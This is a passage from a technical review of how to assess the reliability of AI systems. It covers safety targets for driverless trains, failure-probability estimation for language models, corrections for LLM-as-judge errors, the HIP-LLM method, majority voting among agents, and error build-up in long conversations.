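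In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, likewise found no generally agreed norms for good safety practice in AI. ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for a structured safety argument from developers but sets no numerical requirements tied to integrity levels. IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. Braband and Schäbe argue that this advice does not cover AI that performs the control function itself.

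Without an agreed number, developers often use human performance as the reference. Thomas and Conrad report that a common assumption of one human error in 1,000 hours would lead to strict targets for trains. However, one study found that train drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility.

Published targets for driverless trains vary widely as a result. Thomas and Conrad cite an analysis that assigns driving functions levels from SIL 1 to SIL 3. They also cite a German research project, safe.trAIn, which considers a pfd of 1% appropriate. At two obstacles a day, a pfd of 1% would allow about 8 × 10⁻⁴ missed obstacles per hour, over 8,000 times the rate in the freight-train analysis. A single two-channel module with an error probability of 0.04 per channel could meet the 1% target even if a fifth of each channel's failures were common to both.

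## Language models and multi-agent workflows

The components discussed so far each have one fixed job, such as detecting obstacles. A language model replies to whatever a user writes, so one person may use it to write code and another to dispute a bill. Zhao therefore argues that its reliability is specific to a particular user and use. Two customers of the same service can experience different failure rates because they ask for different things, or because one accepts replies that the other cannot use.

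His running example is an invented support service that answers billing questions and can refer a case to staff. The table applies his ten modelling decisions to it.

| Decision | What the assessor of the billing service has to settle |
|---|---|
| Claim | Whether to state a failure probability, an expected severity or a rate per hour |
| Unit | Whether a demand is one reply or one whole dispute |
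| Failure and severity | Whether an awkward phrase counts, or only serious errors such as wrong advice |
| Oracle | Who or what judges the conversations, and how often the judgement is wrong |
| Random process | Which statistical model fits the outcomes |
| Dependence | Whether conversations share a customer, an incident or retrieved documents |
| Operational profile | How often each kind of dispute occurs, and in which languages |
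| Variation within a demand | How customers word the same request |
| Uncertainty | Which sources of error the confidence bound includes |
| Lifetime | Which changes to the model, its instructions or its users require a new assessment |

Suppose the company requires a 95% upper bound below 2.5% on the probability of a serious failure per dispute. In Zhao's illustration, the estimate is 1.8% but the bound is 2.9%, so the evidence does not support acceptance. Twelve failures in 667 independent disputes would give these figures. At the same failure rate, the company would need about 1,450 disputes in total to meet the requirement.

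Zhao acknowledges that claims about specific user groups are harder to support because small groups provide little data. Showing a probability of failure on demand below 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 failure-free demands for one group, and nearly 15,000 in total for 50 groups assessed separately. He presents his approach as a research agenda, and nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

### Demands, failures and random replies

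Treating a whole dispute as one demand, instead of each reply, can raise the probability of failure on demand (pfd) by a factor of nearly ten. If 1% of replies fail independently and a dispute takes ten replies, 9.6% of disputes contain at least one failure. The assessor also has to decide whether a dispute has failed if the customer gives up or the service refers the case to staff.

The definition of failure can change how models compare. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 replies from each model, 100 for each of 90 prompts, and applied several definitions. The ratios between the models' failure rates varied with the definition, partly because the broader definitions also counted replies such as gibberish.

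The 100 replies per prompt were necessary because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good reply and then a bad one. In the formula for the pfd, the oracle's verdict of 0 or 1 on each demand becomes a probability f(x) that the reply to demand x fails:

pfd = Σ P(x) · f(x), summed over all possible demands x.

Repeated replies measure f(x) for the chosen prompts but provide little evidence about other prompts. In one coding experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 47.1% of 257 problems on the first attempt and 49.4% within three attempts. If each attempt had an independent 47.1% chance of success, three attempts would have solved about 85%, so most failures depended on the problem rather than on chance.

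The wording of a prompt also affects how often a model fails. Zhao cites experiments in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning altered the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. If K(x|d) is the probability that a user who wants d writes x, and f(x) is the probability that the model fails on x, the failure probability for that demand is the average of f(x) weighted by K(x|d). Suppose 90% of customers use a wording on which the model fails 1% of the time, and 10% use one on which it fails 20% of the time. The failure probability is then 2.9%, but a test with only the common wording would give an estimate of 1%. Prompts sampled directly from real use already include this variation in wording, so the assessor should not add it again.

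### Judges that are themselves models

Having people check thousands of replies is expensive, so developers often use another language model as a judge. The failure rate calculated from its verdicts needs the correction for oracle errors described earlier, which divides by s − f, where s is the share of real failures the judge detects and f is its false-alarm rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates s and f from a calibration set that people have also labeled, and includes the uncertainty from that set in the confidence interval.

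This uncertainty can be larger than the pfd. Suppose a judge detects 90% of failures and wrongly fails 5% of good replies. If the true pfd is 1%, the judge fails 5.9% of replies, most of them good ones. Checking its verdicts on 1,000 good replies gives the false-alarm rate with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, which becomes about 0.8 points in the corrected pfd estimate. Even with unlimited test replies, the 95% upper bound on the pfd would typically be about 2.3%.

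Weaker judges make the correction unstable. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured s − f for judges marking answers to questions from a public benchmark. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 for answers by one model and 0.09 for answers by another. The correction divides by this score, so a score of 0.09 multiplies any error in the recorded failure rate by about 11. On mathematics questions, a better judge scored 0.67 and 0.64 for the same two models.

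Because the score depends on the model under test, developers cannot safely reuse one model's calibration for another. When Fiedler did so, one comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Updating the model under test could cause the same problem. Adding more judges may not help, because judges that share a bias will agree.

### Why a benchmark score is not a pfd

A benchmark score is the share of selected tasks that a model completes under a given scoring rule. It is useful for comparing models on those tasks. But a benchmark usually presents each task in only one wording and in a new session, and its scoring rule may not match what a particular user counts as a failure.

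Reweighting the results to match real use can correct the mix of tasks, but not these other differences. Even a representative score must be converted to estimate the success rate on a longer job. A model that succeeds on 99% of independent tasks has only a 37% chance of completing 100 without a failure.

### How HIP-LLM calculates reliability

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes HIP-LLM, a Bayesian method for estimating the probability that a model completes its next n tasks without failure. Each task starts a new session and is drawn independently from a stated operational profile.

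The assessor first sorts tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and divides each domain into subdomains. Suppose the model completes C of N test tasks in one subdomain. The prior for its success probability there is a Beta distribution with mean μ and weight ν, where ν works like a number of earlier observations. For given values of μ and ν, the posterior mean is

(C + μν)/(N + ν).

All subdomains in a domain share μ and ν, so the results in one affect the estimates for the others. If μ is 0.8 and ν is 30, a model that completes all 20 tasks in a small subdomain gets an estimate of 0.88. With 2,000 successes in 2,000 tasks, the estimate would be 0.997, because the prior would have little weight. Each domain has its own μ and ν, so coding results do not affect the estimates for reasoning.

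The assessor gives μ a Beta prior with parameters a and b, and ν a Gamma prior with parameters c and d. The assessor states a range for each of these four parameters instead of a single value. HIP-LLM calculates the posterior for many combinations of parameter values within the ranges and reports the lowest and highest results.

These ranges can allow more than the assessor intends. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues express a belief that reliability lies between 0.8 and 0.9 by letting a vary from 8 to 18 and b from 2 to 4. The prior mean of μ is a/(a + b), so the ranges also allow a mean of 8/12, or about 0.67. The method is less cautious than conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) in another respect, because it considers only priors of this mathematical form.

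The last step applies the profile. If θᵢⱼ is the success probability in subdomain j of domain i, Ωᵢⱼ is that subdomain's share of the domain's tasks and Wᵢ is the domain's share of all tasks, the probability of success on the next task is

p = Σ Wᵢ Ωᵢⱼ θᵢⱼ, summed over all subdomains.

If a model completes each task independently with probability p, it completes all n tasks with probability pⁿ. Since p is uncertain, HIP-LLM calculates a distribution for pⁿ under each prior, and the lowest and highest of these distributions bound the reliability claim.

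### How the mix of tasks changes the result

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues demonstrated the method with two coding benchmarks and two reading tests on four models from 2024 and 2025, which newer models have since overtaken. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, but only 55.2% on RACE-H, a multiple-choice test at high-school level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% on BoolQ and 84.0% on RACE-H.

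They then varied the assumed share of RACE-H questions in use. The table combines the published scores with the three mixes they tried but leaves out the uncertainty HIP-LLM would add.

| Share of RACE-H questions | GPT-4o, next task | GPT-4o, next ten tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5, next task | Claude Sonnet 4.5, next ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 26% | 89% | 33% |
| 51.7% | 72% | 4% | 87% | 25% |
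| 90% | 59% | 0.5% | 85% | 19% |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be almost equally reliable for users who mostly ask yes-or-no questions. For users who mostly ask RACE-H questions, GPT-4o's probability of failure on demand (pfd) would be 41%, nearly three times Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The question mixes were illustrative, and nobody had measured how often real users ask each kind.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that all four models have a probability of about 0.80 to 0.87 of succeeding on the next task, and they rank GPT-4o second. But their own scores and task shares give GPT-4o a probability of about 0.68, the lowest of the four.

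The HIP-LLM paper also compares its method with simpler Bayesian methods on artificial data with a known reliability of 0.586. With small samples and the correct profile, HIP-LLM's 90% interval was 0.545 to 0.610, slightly wider than the 0.549 to 0.606 from a basic model with uniform priors. Two of the three results for large samples must contain an error, because the reported medians lie outside the 90% intervals. The experiments therefore do not show that HIP-LLM is more accurate than a simple model that uses the same profile. HIP-LLM's advantage is showing how much the result depends on the prior.

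### Three agents and a vote

In a multi-agent workflow, several language models each do part of a job and pass on their results. Tunctürk and colleagues extended HIP-LLM to such a system. In their case study, one agent finds a chemical's page on the European Chemicals Agency website, a second captures the page as images, and a third reads the hazard statements from them. They gave the third agent's task to three different models and kept every statement that a majority reported.

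HIP-LLM supplies a lower and an upper pfd for each agent in each class of demand. If v is the probability that the voting rule itself fails and Φ is the probability that at least two agents fail, the system's pfd in that class is

v + (1 − v)Φ.

The system's overall pfd is the average of the classes' pfds, weighted by the operational profile. Tunctürk and colleagues assumed that 20% of substances have one hazard statement and 80% have more. They tested nine substances ten times each and set v to 0.001.

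| Configuration | Failures, one statement | Failures, several statements | Lower and upper pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.0005 to 0.036 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 0.082 to 0.126 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 0.339 to 0.377 |
| Vote, calculated from the three agents | – | – | 0.036 to 0.062 |
| Vote, from its observed results | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 0.012 to 0.050 |

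The vote was more reliable than either of the weaker agents, but the study does not show that it was more reliable than GPT-5-mini alone. If the three agents fail independently with probabilities a, b and c, where c belongs to the best agent, voting improves on that agent only if

c > ab/(1 − a − b + 2ab).

The right-hand side is 7.8% for the observed failure rates of the two weaker agents on substances with several statements. GPT-5-mini's upper pfd for that class was 2.6%, so if the agents failed independently, the vote would make the system less reliable than GPT-5-mini alone. Voting would help if the three agents were equally good. For example, if each had a pfd of 10% and failed independently, the system's pfd would be 2.8%.

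The evidence is too limited to settle the comparison. The nine substances were not a random sample, and ten runs on the same substance are not ten independent demands. All seven Gemini failures came from one substance. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead of runs, the range for GPT-5-mini widened to 0.004–0.34, and the range for the vote widened to 0.05–0.41.

The profile was also an assumption, although the framework can estimate one from a usage log. Sorting the log into the two classes would require knowing how many hazard statements each substance has, which is what the system is supposed to determine. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest sorting by a property known in advance, such as molecular size.

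The allowance for common failures is also narrow. It bases the shared part on the best agent's pfd, which is close to zero here, so even the maximum setting raises the upper pfd of the vote only from 0.062 to 0.072. Failures shared by the two weaker agents can have a larger effect. If Qwen made the same error whenever Gemini failed, the vote would fail on about 10% of substances with several statements, compared with about 4% if failures were independent.

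The voting rule also needs testing. The vote failed only once, when a server error removed one agent and one of the remaining two omitted a statement. The calculation did not include this case. It also left out the first two agents, because every test used saved pages. If the first agent fetched the wrong page for 2% of substances, the system's probability of failure on demand would be about 2% or more, however many agents read the page.

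### Failures in long conversations

HIP-LLM assumes that tasks are independent once the success probabilities are known, and the workflow study assumes the same about successive demands. Both also assume that scoring is correct and that the models do not change. A long conversation breaks the independence assumption because the model's earlier replies become part of its input.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested this by varying the share of errors in earlier turns. Models, including larger ones, made more mistakes when that share was higher. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) likewise reports that errors spread from turn to turn because models rely too heavily on their previous replies. In the Klotz model's terms, this is positive dependence.

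In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) gave models 48 mathematics problems one piece at a time. GPT-4o-mini solved 90% when its context contained only the user's messages and 69% when it also contained the model's own replies. In a second experiment, older and smaller models had to track quantities such as stock levels over 100 turns. Accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within 20 turns, although the questions got no harder. Accuracy stayed more than 0.5 higher when a program replaced the conversation with a correct summary of the current state. The replies remained fairly coherent as accuracy fell, and none of the warning signals Şenol tested worked reliably across models.

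Dependence between failures can make a reliability claim too pessimistic or too optimistic. Suppose an assistant fails on 5% of tasks. If the failures are independent, it has a 60% chance of completing ten tasks in a row. Now suppose 10% of sessions go wrong from the start and fail on half their tasks, while the others never fail. The average failure rate is still 5%, but the chance of ten successes in a session is 90%, so the formula pⁿ, which assumes independence, is too pessimistic. However, 1,000 test tasks from 100 such sessions contain only as much information about the probability of failure on demand (pfd) as 190 independent tasks, so a bound that ignores the grouping is too optimistic. If failures also become more common as conversations grow, tests in new sessions will underestimate the pfd.

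The HIP-LLM experiments do not settle how much dependence between tasks matters. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues asked a model 300 BoolQ questions in one session and then recalculated reliability with success rates of 91.5%, 94.0% and 94.5%. This shows the effect of changing the average success rate, but the calculation still treated the tasks as independent.

In *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) replaced the independence assumption with a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state persists from task to task and changes the success probability. For a Claude model on the two reading tests, they fitted three states with success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%. The 95% interval for reliability was 0.22 wide, much wider than HIP-LLM's. They suggest that ignoring dependence leads to overconfidence.

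Their own checks weaken that explanation. Shuffling the results should have removed any dependence on order, but the interval stayed as wide, at 0.23. On artificial data with no dependence, the hidden Markov model still gave an interval almost six times as wide as HIP-LLM's. Much of the extra width therefore seems to come from the more flexible model. The experiment also joined benchmark questions into artificial sessions, which Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues say do not represent real conversations.

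An assessor can avoid modelling the dependence within a conversation by treating the whole conversation as one demand, as with the video clips. For agents that use tools, Zhao suggests treating a complete mission as the unit and checking the actions along the way, since an agent can give a correct final answer after doing something unacceptable. The test conversations must be as long as those in real use, because a test of five-turn conversations would end before most of the decline that Şenol observed.
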